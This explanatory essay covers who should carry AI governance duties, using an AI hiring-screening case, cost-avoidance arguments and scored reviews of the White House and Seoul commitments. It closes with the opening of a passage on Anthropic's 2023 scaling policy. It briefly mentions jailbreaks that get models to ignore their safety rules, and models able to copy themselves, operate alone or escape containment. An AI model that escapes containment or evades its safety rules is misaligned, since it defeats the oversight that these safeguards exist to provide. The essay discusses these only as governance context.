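# Who should carry the duties of AI governance: developers, deployers or regulators

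## The parties, the kinds of duty and the grounds for assigning them

AI governance consists of the laws, company policies and public institutions that people use to try to limit the harm artificial intelligence does. Much of the disagreement about it is over who has to act. Developers train AI models or build systems from them. Deployers use those systems in their own work, such as an employer that uses one to screen job applicants. Regulators are the public authorities that set, check or enforce rules. When a system does damage, each party can usually blame another that might have prevented it, often fairly.

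The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US federal agency, collected public comments on the question. NTIA's *Ensure Accountability Across the AI Lifecycle and Value Chain* (2024) accepts that developers make the early decisions about a model and know things about it that nobody else does, and that a system's effects depend heavily on where and how a deployer uses it. The agency concluded that both should be accountable, which is hard to dispute but leaves open which duties each should carry.

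### One product, from the model to the job applicant

LinkedIn sells recruiters an AI agent (software that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision) called Hiring Assistant. According to the trade publication HR Dive, it evaluates applicants by reading their LinkedIn profiles, résumés and answers to screening questions, and it can do a first screening through LinkedIn's messaging service.

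The developer of the underlying language model is at the top of the chain. Outsiders cannot say for certain who that is. The AI Agent Index, a catalogue of AI agents hosted at MIT, lists the model in its entry *LinkedIn Talent Agents* as unclear but probably OpenAI's, since LinkedIn's other AI products use OpenAI models. The developer knows what went into the training and which tests the model failed, and it can retrain the model or refuse to sell it for some purposes. But it does not see how the model is eventually used, and Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, treat this as normal for model developers.

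LinkedIn, too, is a developer (the EU AI Act's word is "provider"), since it builds a system. According to Computer Weekly, LinkedIn built the agent on LangGraph, a framework for coordinating AI agents, and set it to search a database of a billion members. LinkedIn decides what instructions the agent gets and what data it reads. It is also well placed to compare results across all its customers, which no single customer can do. If a fault lies deep inside somebody else's model, LinkedIn may have to ask for a repair or work around the problem.

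The employer is the deployer. It knows the job, the local law and the people it hires. It can also stop using the software, but it has little means of knowing when it should, because it can learn only a limited amount about how the software works. In *Algorithm as Agent*, Chang (2026) argues that employers who use Workday, another seller of applicant-screening software, can neither inspect the vendor's proprietary decision rules nor supervise them in real time. These employers can cancel the contract, switch off or reconfigure features, audit the results and overrule individual decisions.

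Job applicants see almost nothing of how they are screened. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with a disability, applied for more than a hundred jobs through Workday's platform, and every employer turned him down, often within minutes. In February 2023 he sued Workday but not the employers. A federal judge let part of the case go ahead in July 2024, reasoning that a vendor can become an employer's legal agent by taking over part of its hiring, and can then be liable for "disparate impact", meaning a practice that looks neutral but disadvantages a protected group. Neither that ruling nor the June 2026 ruling discussed by the law firm Duane Morris decided whether the software discriminates.

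The regulator, here the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), stands outside the chain. Its guidance can reach every employer and vendor at once, but it relies on firms and complainants for most of its information, and its priorities depend on elections. According to Chang, the EEOC removed its 2023 guidance on AI hiring tools from its website in January 2025, and that April the president ordered federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority.

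Reed and colleagues give three reasons why knowledge doesn't always travel along the chain to whoever needs it. Firms keep what they know to themselves, probably for commercial reasons. A firm may not realise that it has created a risk. Or the risk may come from combining two firms' components, so that it is in neither component alone and appears only in use. Information also has to travel back up the chain. Brown (2023), in *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains*, points out that a small company selling directly to customers may lack the power or access to fix a fault it has found, and needs a way to report it to the supplier that can.

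Real supply chains are more complicated than this one. Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, started from 36 large model developers, collected more than 13,000 public documents from November 2022 to October 2026, and found relationships among about 9,700 organisations. Many of these organisations hold several roles at once. OpenAI, for instance, does research, supplies models to other firms and runs its own chatbot. The map leaves out private deals and is densest around the big developers, so it probably understates how complicated the relationships are further down the chain. This matters for anyone writing a rule because "developer" and "deployer" describe what a firm does in a given case, and one firm can owe both sets of duties for the same product.

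### Five kinds of duty

A duty can take quite different legal forms, and the form matters nearly as much as the party that bears it.

| Kind of duty | What it is | What it could look like in hiring |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary commitment | A public promise by a company that no law requires and no authority can enforce as such | The model developer promises to test each new model for bias |
| Disclosure duty | A legal duty to publish or report something | The vendor must publish how often its tool rejects men and women |
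| Conduct duty | A legal duty to do something or refrain from it | The employer must have a person review every rejection |
| Liability | A legal obligation to pay for or remedy harm, which a court decides after the event | A rejected applicant wins damages |
| Pre-release review | Examination of a model by a public authority before the developer may release it, or before it does | A government institute tests the model before launch |

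These forms of duty apply at different times. Pre-release review takes place before anyone knows most of a model's uses. Liability applies once the harm is clear, but only if the victim notices it and can afford to sue, and someone rejected by software within minutes may never learn that software was involved. Disclosure duties also differ from conduct duties, because a firm can satisfy a disclosure duty by publishing an accurate account of bad practice.

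The forms can also combine. Many developers of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of their time) publish a safety framework, which states which severe risks the firm tests for and what it will do at given levels of risk. On its own, the framework is a voluntary commitment. A statute that requires the firm to publish it creates a disclosure duty, and one that also requires the firm to follow it adds a conduct duty.

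Companies also divide liability among themselves by contract. In *AI Governance Roundtable #1*, a record of a discussion among industry, government and academic participants in Singapore, Norhashim mentions developers who promise to cover their customers' losses from copyright claims, and banks that negotiate special terms because regulators hold them directly liable for failures and bias. Such contracts settle which firm pays, but they do little for an applicant, who is not a party to them.

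### Why one party rather than another

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked experts about responsibility for AI risks. Their Delphi study had 272 participants and three rounds, between which participants could see one another's anonymous reasoning and revise their answers. For most of the 24 risks, the experts gave a median responsibility rating of 4 or 5 out of 5 both to developers of general-purpose models and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. Members of the public subject to AI decisions mostly received a 2 or 3, although the experts judged them, along with users, the most vulnerable.

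This is a useful record of what specialists think, but it is incomplete as an argument because the survey defined responsibility as obligation, capability and causal influence all at once. Readers can't tell from a score of 5 which of these the expert had in mind, and in the hiring case they can belong to different parties.

Causation is one ground for assigning duties, but several parties can contribute to the same harm. If a model learned a bias from its training data, the vendor used it to rank résumés and the employer acted on the ranking, the rejection depended on all three. The Singapore participants tried to narrow down who was responsible by analogy. If a model is like a raw material, its developer is responsible only for its general soundness, as a steel mill is for its steel. If it is like a manufactured component, with design choices that only its maker understands, responsibility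 extends back to the developer. The component analogy seems closer for a closed commercial model. It is weaker for a model whose inner workings anyone can download and study, because the deployer could have examined them.

Lawyers most often assign duties on the grounds of control and knowledge, and both are needed because a party can prevent harm only if it knows of the danger and can act on it. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues on this basis against leaving everything to the model developer, since some risks arise only once a model is part of a particular agent, with particular tools, in a particular setting. It also warns that software suppliers have at times pushed risk management onto their end users, which fails when those users have no practical control. Both points apply to the employer with the screening tool. The employer is the only party that can see the whole hiring decision,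 but it can't inspect how the software works.

The argument from profit is that fairness requires a business that gains from a risky activity to bear the resulting losses, rather than leave them with whoever gets hurt. The business can also spread the loss over everyone who benefits by raising its prices a little. On this ground, every commercial firm in the chain owes something. Profit can conflict with causation as a ground, because a volunteer who releases a model for free owes little or nothing on the basis of profit, even if the model caused the harm.

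Ability to pay, as a ground, assigns duties to whichever firm is largest. The main argument for it is that a victim gets nothing from a judgment against a firm too poor to pay. Taken alone, it is a weak ground because it would make a careful rich firm answer for a careless poor one. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a study of mock jurors, cites research by Hans that found no support for the simple "deep pockets" account of verdicts against companies, although people often suspect juries of reasoning this way.

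Democratic authority concerns who should decide how much risk the public accepts, whereas the other grounds help to decide who should carry out a precaution. A company has no mandate to set that level of risk, and it has a conflict of interest. Saeri and colleagues describe how a developer that slows down for safety bears the full competitive disadvantage, while most of the benefit goes to others. This is a strong reason for regulators to set the duty but a much weaker one for them to perform it, since they typically know less about the model than its developer and less about the job than the employer.

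### The cheapest cost avoider

One ground for assigning duties comes with a method for choosing among the parties. The American legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed that the law should place the cost of accidents on whoever can prevent them most cheaply, the "cheapest cost avoider". Pardolesi and Tassone's *Guido Calabresi on Torts* describes the aim of his scheme as minimising the sum of three costs: the combined cost of accidents and precautions against them, the hardship of losses that fall on people who cannot spread them, and the expense of running the legal system.

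The usual rule for careless conduct works differently. Under the formula of the US judge Learned Hand, from a case of 1947, a party is negligent if it skipped a precaution for which

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of the accident and L the size of the loss. A court applying the formula has to work out whether this particular defendant should have done more. Calabresi and his co-author Hirschoff suggested in 1972 that the court should merely identify the party "in the best position to make the cost-benefit analysis" and to act on it. That party then pays for accidents whether or not it was careless, and has every reason to do the sums properly.

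An Italian judgment of 2003 illustrates the idea. A schoolgirl in Venice fell against the glass wall of a gymnasium during a lesson and was severely injured. The court found the school authorities negligent, adding as an economic reason that they were in the best position to control the risk and could invest in precautions and buy insurance, whereas the girl could have protected herself only by giving up gymnastics.

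Suppose a language model has two flaws. The first affects everybody who uses the model. The developer can fix it once for $2 million, or 1,000 deployers can each work around it for $10,000. If nobody acts, the expected harm is $30 million. The second flaw matters only to 50 deployers who use the model in hiring, and they can check for it at $10,000 each. The developer doesn't know which uses are sensitive, so it would have to test every one it could think of, for $5 million. The expected harm is $1.5 million.

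| | Developer acts | Deployers act | Nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaw in every use | $2 million | $10 million | $30 million |
| Flaw in hiring only | $5 million | $0.5 million | $1.5 million |

The developer should have the duty to deal with the first flaw, and the deployer should have the duty to deal with the hiring flaw. The consequences of assigning a duty to the wrong party depend on the kind of duty. If the law makes the developer liable for the hiring flaw, a rational developer will pay the expected $1.5 million in damages rather than spend $5 million on testing, and the discrimination will continue. If the law instead orders the developer to test, the tests will happen but will cost more than three times the value of the harm they prevent.

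The two flaws look identical to a single deployer. In each case the precaution costs $10,000 and the expected harm is $30,000 ($30 million over 1,000 firms, or $1.5 million over 50). Under Hand's formula, a court would find the deployer negligent for skipping the precaution in either case. The court would have to compare the parties to see that the developer could have dealt with the flaw in every use for the equivalent of $2,000 per deployer.

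Testing a general-purpose model for particular uses is generally expensive for its developer. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) explain in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* that evaluators of a single-task system can compare its answers with known outcomes for that task, but have no such target for a general-purpose model. They measure its broad abilities on benchmarks instead, and the scores are often a poor guide to how well it will do a specific job, such as ranking nurses' résumés. The paper argues that rules aimed at the model itself therefore tend to be broad but shallow, and to rely on features such as the amount of computing power, which are easy to measure but poorly related to most harms. It recommends regulating uses.

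Assigning the duty to deployers seems right for discrimination in hiring. It fits less well where the danger is much the same whoever deploys the model, as when a model would help someone build a weapon. Such a risk resembles a flaw that appears in every use of the model. Saeri and colleagues add that, for the most severe harms, a deployer's intervention would come too late or be too small.

When bargaining is easy, the party that can do the work most cheaply ends up doing it, whichever party the law makes responsible. If the law had made deployers responsible for the first flaw, each could have offered the developer $2,000 for the repair and saved $8,000. A bank may be able to negotiate such a deal, but a thousand small firms probably won't, because each would like the others to pay. Norhashim also reports a concern that developers with few competitors offer their terms on a take-it-or-leave-it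 basis. The law's initial choice of party therefore matters most when deployers are numerous and weak.

A more basic objection is that legislators don't have the figures in the table. *The Economics of Strict Liability* summarises Professor Rizzo's view that technological change, disputes over what was foreseeable and the lack of an objective measure of social cost make the search for efficiency an illusion. This objection has force for AI, because a model's uses and repair costs can change within months. But a rule-maker needs only a rough sense of which party's cost is lower, and in the example the gaps are fivefold and tenfold.

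The cost comparison also leaves out rights. If checking for the hiring flaw cost $2 million instead of $0.5 million, the cheapest course would be to let the discrimination happen, which anti-discrimination law does not permit. Pardolesi and Tassone stress that Calabresi wanted welfare to count together with justice and fairness, and that he thought economics was badly suited to basic questions of identity or morality.

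The last difficulty is that the costs in the table are fixed, while real firms change their behavior in response to the rule. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, model a general-purpose developer that brings a technology to some level of safety and a specialist firm that adapts it and can make it safer. The two share revenue that grows with the final level of safety. Each firm's cost is proportional to the square of the safety it adds.

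Suppose, in the simplest version of the model and with made-up numbers, that the developer reaches safety level x and the specialist brings it to y. Revenue is 4y, the firms split it equally and both cost factors are 1. The developer earns 2y − x² and the specialist earns 2y − (y − x)². With no rule, each firm does best by adding one unit, so safety ends at 2 and each earns 3. Now suppose the law sets a minimum of 1.8 for the specialist only. The developer can stop investing, because the specialist must make up the whole difference. The developer's earnings rise to 3.6 and the specialist's fall to 0.36, while the rule makes the product less safe, lowering safety from 2 to 1.8.

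Laufer and colleagues show that this happens under a wide range of conditions, and that suitable minimum standards for both firms can make the product safer and leave both firms better off than having no rule. Their result describes a simplified market and uses no data from a real one. Still, it qualifies the answer to the hiring flaw. If those downstream have a duty, the developer may need one too, or it may drop precautions it would otherwise have taken.

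### Many hands

The discussion so far has treated the parties separately, each with one flaw, but a harm often comes from many small contributions, none of which looks like the cause. Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, called this the problem of many hands: when many officials contribute in many ways to a decision, it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible.

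Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, starts from two ordinary conditions of responsibility. The person's act or omission must be a cause of the outcome, and the person must not have acted in ignorance or under compulsion. Organisations give people excuses on both counts. A common one is "if I hadn't done it, someone else would have", which is often true. But if it excuses one person, it also excuses every possible replacement, and nobody is responsible. Thompson therefore counts an act as a cause if it would have been necessary for the outcome had there been no other sufficient act. On this test, a model developer cannot excuse itself by saying that the vendor would otherwise have bought a rival's model.

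He also recommends describing the outcome narrowly. Hundreds of people are responsible for "discrimination in hiring", but only two or three may be responsible for the failure to compare rejection rates by race after the software update. Deliberate or negligent ignorance is no excuse. An executive can be responsible for a mistake without having foreseen it, so long as mistakes of that sort were likely.

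Even so, he concedes that the blame one can fairly assign to individuals often adds up to less than the harm. He would still have an inquiry identify the individuals whose actions contributed to a failure, partly to separate their errors from faults in the organisation's structure. For structural faults, he would name overseers in advance whose explicit job is to watch for them and make or recommend changes, so that everyone knows whom to hold to account if the overseers fail. They must be both independent and well informed, but these requirements conflict because the best information tends to come from friends inside the organisation.

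Thompson's cases are mostly large organisations, where somebody has the authority to appoint an overseer. No one has that authority over a chain of separate companies unless a law grants it. This strengthens the case for having regulators make sure that every task in the chain has an owner, which is a narrower job than testing models.

The alternative is to divide responsibility. Reed and colleagues would keep the organisation that uses the AI primarily responsible, but also hold suppliers responsible according to their contribution, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent harm. (Microsoft, a large supplier of AI to such organisations, funded the research.) *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion using the economics of accidents. It argues that where several parties can each reduce a harm, any party that faces no liability will invest too little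 in preventing it. In its example, a human supervisor who approves the final step takes the blame, while the designer of the component that caused the error does not. Colorado's 2026 law divides fault between developers and deployers in certain discrimination cases, so the paper slightly overstates its case when it says that no jurisdiction has yet allocated this liability deliberately.

Dividing responsibility among firms may require a victim to sue several of them and prove each one's share, often with evidence that the firms hold. This raises the third of Calabresi's costs, that of running the legal system.

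### How to tell whether a rule changed anything

Every ground above depends partly on the prediction that a duty will change how a party behaves. To test this, we can compare conduct before and after a rule takes effect, both at the firms it covers and at similar firms it does not. Looking only at covered firms is misleading because AI firms change quickly for many reasons. Suppose harmful incidents fall from 40 a year to 28 at covered firms, and from 40 to 32 at uncovered firms. Covered firms would probably have had eight fewer incidents even without the rule, which leaves four of the twelve to credit to it.

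The comparison understates the rule's effect if firms adjust before the rule begins, or if uncovered firms copy the covered ones. A duty to report incidents can also raise the incident count simply because more incidents become known.

It also matters whether one counts published documents, firms' actual practice or harm avoided. Documents are by far the easiest to observe. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the gap between documents and harm. US companies with registered securities must tell investors about material risks, meaning those a reasonable investor would think important. The share of S&P 500 companies that named AI as such a risk rose from 12% in 2023 to 72% in 2025, a large change in what companies publish.

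The researchers then matched AI incidents with the filings of the companies involved. They had filings from both before and after 1,901 incidents. In half of these, the company did not disclose that type of risk before the incident or in its next filing. Filings covered the risk type of 67% of system failures, such as errors and security breaches, but only 2% of harms to society at large, such as damage to the information people rely on. Only about 1% of incidents led a company to revise its text to refer specifically to what had happened. Even if a warning about any AI harm counts as disclosure, the companies made none for 26% of the incidents.

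None of this shows whether the duty to disclose made anyone more careful, since a firm may fix a problem and never write about it. Allmendinger and colleagues cite other research that measures conduct and harm more directly. Injuries at US mines fell after operators had to report their safety records in financial filings, and AI companies narrowed the gaps in their systems' error rates between groups after an independent audit made those gaps public. The evidence they cite on cybersecurity is less encouraging. Companies' warnings used to be associated with later breaches, but the link weakened after official guidance in 2011 led firms to issue the warnings regardless of their actual exposure.

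Harm avoided is the hardest to establish, and for rare disasters this is nearly impossible in the short run. If a catastrophe has a 2% chance of happening each year, there is about a 90% chance that five years will pass without one, even with no rule. A rule that halves the annual risk raises that chance to about 95%. Five years without a catastrophe therefore can't show whether the rule worked, so for the gravest risks the evidence has to come from firms' practices: which tests a firm ran, who outside it could check them, and whether a bad result ever delayed a release.

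## The White House and Seoul commitments: promises scored by outsiders

The first major commitments that leading AI companies made to a government were voluntary. In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI gave the White House eight promises. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI signed that September, and Apple the following July. Under the text, which the White House published as *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies undertook to:

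1. have people inside and outside the company attack their models to find weaknesses ("red-teaming");
2. share information about risks with one another and with governments;
3. protect unreleased model weights (the numbers a model learns in training, which a thief could use to run it) from hackers and insiders;
4. reward outsiders who find and report flaws;
5. help users tell whether audio or images come from AI, for instance with watermarks;
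6. publish reports on what their models can do, where they fail and which uses suit them;
7. prioritise research on societal risks such as discrimination and loss of privacy;
8. build AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer.

Some of these commitments are easy to check, such as whether a company pays outsiders for finding flaws in its models. The promise on societal risks is harder to check because it includes "advancing privacy" and "protecting children", and almost any technology company can point to something it has done about both.

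It is also unclear which models the promises cover. Promises that mention particular models apply only to those more powerful than "the current industry frontier", which at the time included GPT-4 and Claude 2. If "current" means July 2023, nearly every company's best model would eventually be covered. If it means the day of release, the promises cover only a model more powerful than all its rivals. For the September signatories, the White House changed the comparison to each company's own most advanced model.

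The second set of promises came from the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, where the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Nine of the 16 had already signed the White House commitments. The other seven were xAI, Mistral of France, Naver and Samsung of South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu of China. Four more companies joined later.

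According to the text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company promised to publish a safety framework for severe risks by the next summit, which France hosted in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable and explain what the company would do if it reached one. In the extreme case, the companies promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". They could change their approach as the science developed, but only if they told the public and gave reasons.

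### Why governments accepted promises

In 2023 legislation was some way off, and governments wanted something in place sooner. The White House called the July promises "only a first step" towards binding obligations, and the companies intended to keep them until regulations covered substantially the same issues. In September it described the promises as steps that companies could take "now" while it worked on regulation (*Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023). The law firm DWT also expected binding rules to take time and thought the promises gave "some measure of accountability" until then (*White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies*, 2023).

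Promises are also more flexible than statutes. Companies can try different ways of meeting them and can aim at something other than minimizing legal risk. This flexibility mattered in 2023 because nobody had a settled method for testing whether a model could, say, help someone build a biological weapon. The White House text described safety evaluation as an open area of scientific inquiry. A statute that prescribed a test that year would probably have prescribed a poor one. Several people interviewed for Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, written a year after the July announcement, said that promises also let policymakers see prototypes of possible rules in action.

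The Seoul promises covered companies from North America, Europe, the Gulf and East Asia, and no single legislature could have bound them all so quickly.

These are good reasons to begin with promises, but their value depends on what the companies then did.

### Sixteen companies and thirty indicators

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) carried out the most thorough check on the White House promises in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*. They broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the White House text, and scored all 16 signatories. A company earned a point only if its own public documents, up to 31 December 2024, showed it had done what the indicator described. Leaks, press reports and outside analyses did not count. Two of the researchers independently scored each of the 480 company-indicator pairs and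 agreed on 363 of them (75.6%). The whole team settled the rest by discussion.

OpenAI came first with 83.3%, or 25 of the 30 points. Anthropic scored 80.0%, Google 76.7% and Microsoft 73.3%. Apple came last with 13.3%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The average was 53.3% and the median 50.0%. The 53.3% figure comes from the results section of the final version, published in the AIES conference proceedings in October 2025. The abstract of that version gives the average as 54%, and other versions give 52% or 53%.

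The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where they averaged 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero. (The results section gives 22.9%. The difference seems to come from Palantir, which gets full marks in the longer version's score table but is listed among the zeros in the text. Counting it as a zero gives 17%.) They did next worst on rewarding outsiders who report flaws, where they averaged 34.4% and eight scored zero.

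Individual indicators are more informative than the totals:

| Indicator | Companies that met it, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Reports what its model can do | 16 |
| Belongs to a forum for sharing safety information | 16 |
| Shares information with other companies | 9 |
| Belongs to a forum that shares information on risks | 7 |
| Red-teams for all the risks that the promise lists | 2 |
| Shares non-public information with the government | 2 |
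| Gives its trust and safety team adequate resources or authority | 2 |
| Has a programme to detect insider threats | 1 |
| Supports initiatives that help citizens understand AI | 0 |

All 16 companies met the top two indicators, and both take little effort. One is describing what a model can do, which also advertises it. The other is joining a forum, and every company got that point because it belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, a government body. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had agreements that let the institute test their models directly.

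### How far to trust the scores

A score of zero can mean that a company did nothing or that it acted but didn't disclose it. This ambiguity matters most for the security of model weights, because a detailed account of a company's defences could help a thief. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that only the commitment on public reporting requires companies to publish what they do.

They reply that disclosure is still part of what the companies took on. The companies made the promises in public, one of the three stated aims was to earn the public's trust, and a promise that nobody can verify does little to build it. They add that for every indicator on weights, at least one company had published enough to earn the point, so the others could probably publish something without weakening their security.

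This reply is stronger for red-teaming than for the security of model weights. In the White House text, the companies also promise to disclose their red-teaming and safety procedures, but not their security measures. A company that stays silent about its red-teaming therefore breaks a promise.

In December 2024 the Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute at New York University, wrote to signatories to ask what specific actions they had taken on each commitment. Amazon's reply (Schrantz, 2025) covered red-teaming, watermarks and the encryption of customers' data, but did not mention model weights. Google answered promise by promise. On weights, it wrote that it keeps its models on its own infrastructure, where it can apply its own security framework, and then described partnerships with other firms. Both companies may do more than they described, but their answers don't establish whether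 they kept their commitments.

A company can also score zero because the promise hardly applied to it. Some signatories mostly don't develop models and have few weights to guard. Meta, which scored zero, was then releasing the weights of its main models for anyone to download. Wang and colleagues criticise the White House for asking the same of companies with such different roles, and recommend writing commitments for a particular company or place in the supply chain.

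High scores can also mislead. The best average, 92.2%, was for watermarking and similar measures, but many companies earned those points because they made no audio or image models and so had nothing to label. Four of the 30 indicators cover this promise, so a company could gain up to 13 percentage points that way. Among the eight companies that made such models, the average was still 83.9%.

Yes-or-no scoring also gives a token effort the same point as a thorough one. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher, told Transformer that Google, Microsoft and Meta ran reward programmes that technically met the promise but excluded "jailbreaks", ways of getting a model to ignore its safety rules. A company can also earn the point for internal red-teaming with rushed tests. Transformer cited a Washington Post report that OpenAI had rushed through its internal testing of GPT-4o in a week.

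The hardest problem is that a high score may reflect what a company would have done anyway. The July 2023 signatories averaged 69.0% and the September group 44.6%. Both groups had more than 15 months before the cut-off, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the July companies' business practices already fitted the promises better. Google told the Brennan Center that its commitments built on work it had begun in 2014. The study has no scores from before July 2023 and none for companies that never signed, so it can show how well the companies' public record matched their promises, but not whether the promises changed anything.

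### Twelve frameworks from twenty signatories

The Seoul promise is easier to test because a company has either published a framework or not, and there is a rough baseline. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) counted four published frameworks in September 2024, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Magic. By March 2025, a few weeks after the deadline, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed twelve, adding Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia and xAI, although xAI's was only a draft. METR, a research nonprofit that evaluates AI models, first proposed such frameworks in 2023.

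The number then stopped growing. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) still counted twelve that December, as did Zhu's *Silent Revision* (2026) the following September. So eight companies published in the six months around the deadline, and none did in the next eighteen. This is better evidence of an effect than anything in the White House scores, because a gradual improvement in safety practice would not produce a cluster around a summit. It isn't conclusive, because the EU was drafting its own requirement for frameworks in the same months, and companies that already planned to publish had more reason to sign.

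Ten of the original 16 signatories published a framework that METR counts. METR does not count IBM's summary of its existing governance practices or Samsung's framework for AI that runs on its devices. Inflection, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu published nothing that METR could list. Of the four later signatories, Magic and Nvidia have frameworks, while 01.AI and MiniMax do not. None of the three Chinese signatories has one, as *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) points out.

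Some companies published a framework without keeping the whole promise. By METR's count, nine of the twelve frameworks set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, nine give conditions for halting a model's deployment and eight give conditions for halting its development. Cohere's does none of these. The Seoul text allows other kinds of threshold, so a framework without capability thresholds may still comply, but the text does call for a commitment to stop in the extreme case. The Midas Project (2025), a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, concluded that most of the original signatories had not fully kept the promise, including Meta and xAI, which are both on METR's list.

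Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) applied a stricter standard in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scoring the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria drawn largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's came first with 34% and Cohere's last with 8%, and the median was 18%. They allow that low scores may be natural in such a young field, but a company that copied its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so a large part of the shortfall isn't due to missing science.

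The companies had also promised to explain changes to their frameworks publicly. Zhu compared successive versions and checked each material change against the company's own account of the revision. In 64% of cases, the company did not say what had changed and in which direction. The figure falls to 30% if a vague mention counts as disclosure. Three quarters of the changes Zhu traced weakened or removed a commitment, and companies left these out of their accounts more often than changes that strengthened one (70% against 52%). That share is probably somewhat high, because Zhu counted a commitment as weakened if it became weaker in one respect and stronger in another. AI models also did much of the coding, and no second person coded the changes independently. Even so, these figures are hard to reconcile with the companies' promise.

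### Vague wording, no checking and no penalty

Vague wording is the easiest of the usual objections to fix. Wang and colleagues recommend that each commitment state a specific goal and what would count as evidence of meeting it. They note that the White House partly did this in 2024, when it obtained promises on sexual images made without consent and gave Meta and Microsoft different duties to suit their platforms. However, precise commitments may attract fewer signatures, because sixteen companies can agree to "protecting children" more easily than to a particular test.

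Neither set of promises named anyone to check whether the companies kept them. Academics and nonprofits took on the job, and they had to work from whatever the companies chose to publish. Governments could have required a progress report after six months, as Wang and colleagues suggest, without passing any law. Anthropic already keeps a public page listing what it has done on each of its commitments. The page is the company's own account, but outsiders can dispute its specific claims.

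The lack of a penalty is harder to repair, because a promise with a penalty is nearly a law. The eight signatories without a framework faced no sanction for missing the Seoul deadline. Four developers had already promised at the 2023 summit in Bletchley, England, to let governments test their models before release. By late April 2024, three of them had not yet given Britain's AI Safety Institute that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

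Competition makes the problem worse. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that when one company lowers its standards, the others face pressure to follow. Recent events fit this account. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, reported that the largest companies had weakened key commitments as their models grew more powerful, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Anthropic, which the institute ranked first, had dropped its promise to pause development unilaterally that February.

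Defenders of voluntary commitments can accept most of this and still argue that promises spread practices that laws later adopted. The record on safety frameworks supports this argument. Anthropic and OpenAI published frameworks in 2023, the Seoul commitments helped increase the number from a handful to twelve, and the EU's code of practice and state laws such as California's SB 53 now call for them. Legislators had real examples to work from, including examples of what goes wrong. The laws resemble the commitments closely enough to make some influence likely, though nobody can show that they would have looked different without Seoul.

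The White House promises have achieved less in this respect. The companies intended them to last until regulation replaced them, but the next administration revoked the executive orders that had set federal safety requirements for AI. The promises remained, and no federal law replaced them.

Laws based on companies' promises can have the same weaknesses as the promises. Stelling and colleagues found that most frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major decisions, including whether to pause development. If a law requires a company to follow its own framework, and the framework says only that the company may consider a pause, the company can release the model and still comply with the law.

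## Anthropic's scaling policy: a promise to pause, and its withdrawal

Anthropic published the first of these safety frameworks, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. In it, the company promised to stop training or releasing more powerful models whenever its precautions fell behind their abilities, which could have cost it a great deal. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a response to the British government's proposals on the subject, called this promise perhaps the policy's most notable aspect. Anthropic withdrew the promise in February 2026.

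### How the 2023 policy worked

The policy covered only catastrophes, which Anthropic (2023) defined as devastation on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, directly caused by a model and impossible without it. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs.

| Level | What the model can do | Main safeguards |
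|---|---|---|
| ASL-1 | Nothing that risks a catastrophe (a chess program, for example) | None |
| ASL-2, including Claude 2, Anthropic's model at the time | Shows early signs of dangerous abilities, but too unreliably to be much use to an attacker | Basic security, training to refuse harmful requests, rules for users |
| ASL-3 | Substantially raises the risk of catastrophic misuse, or shows early signs of being able to copy itself and operate alone | Security that would probably stop criminals from stealing the weights; experts try to get catastrophic help from the model and fail |
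| ASL-4 and above | Left for later | Left for later, though Anthropic had to define the ASL-4 warning signs before training an ASL-3 model |

Each level had two sets of safeguards. Containment measures were meant to prevent theft and escape, so they had to be ready before Anthropic trained a model at that level. Deployment measures were meant to prevent misuse, and had to be ready before anyone, including Anthropic's staff, used the model.

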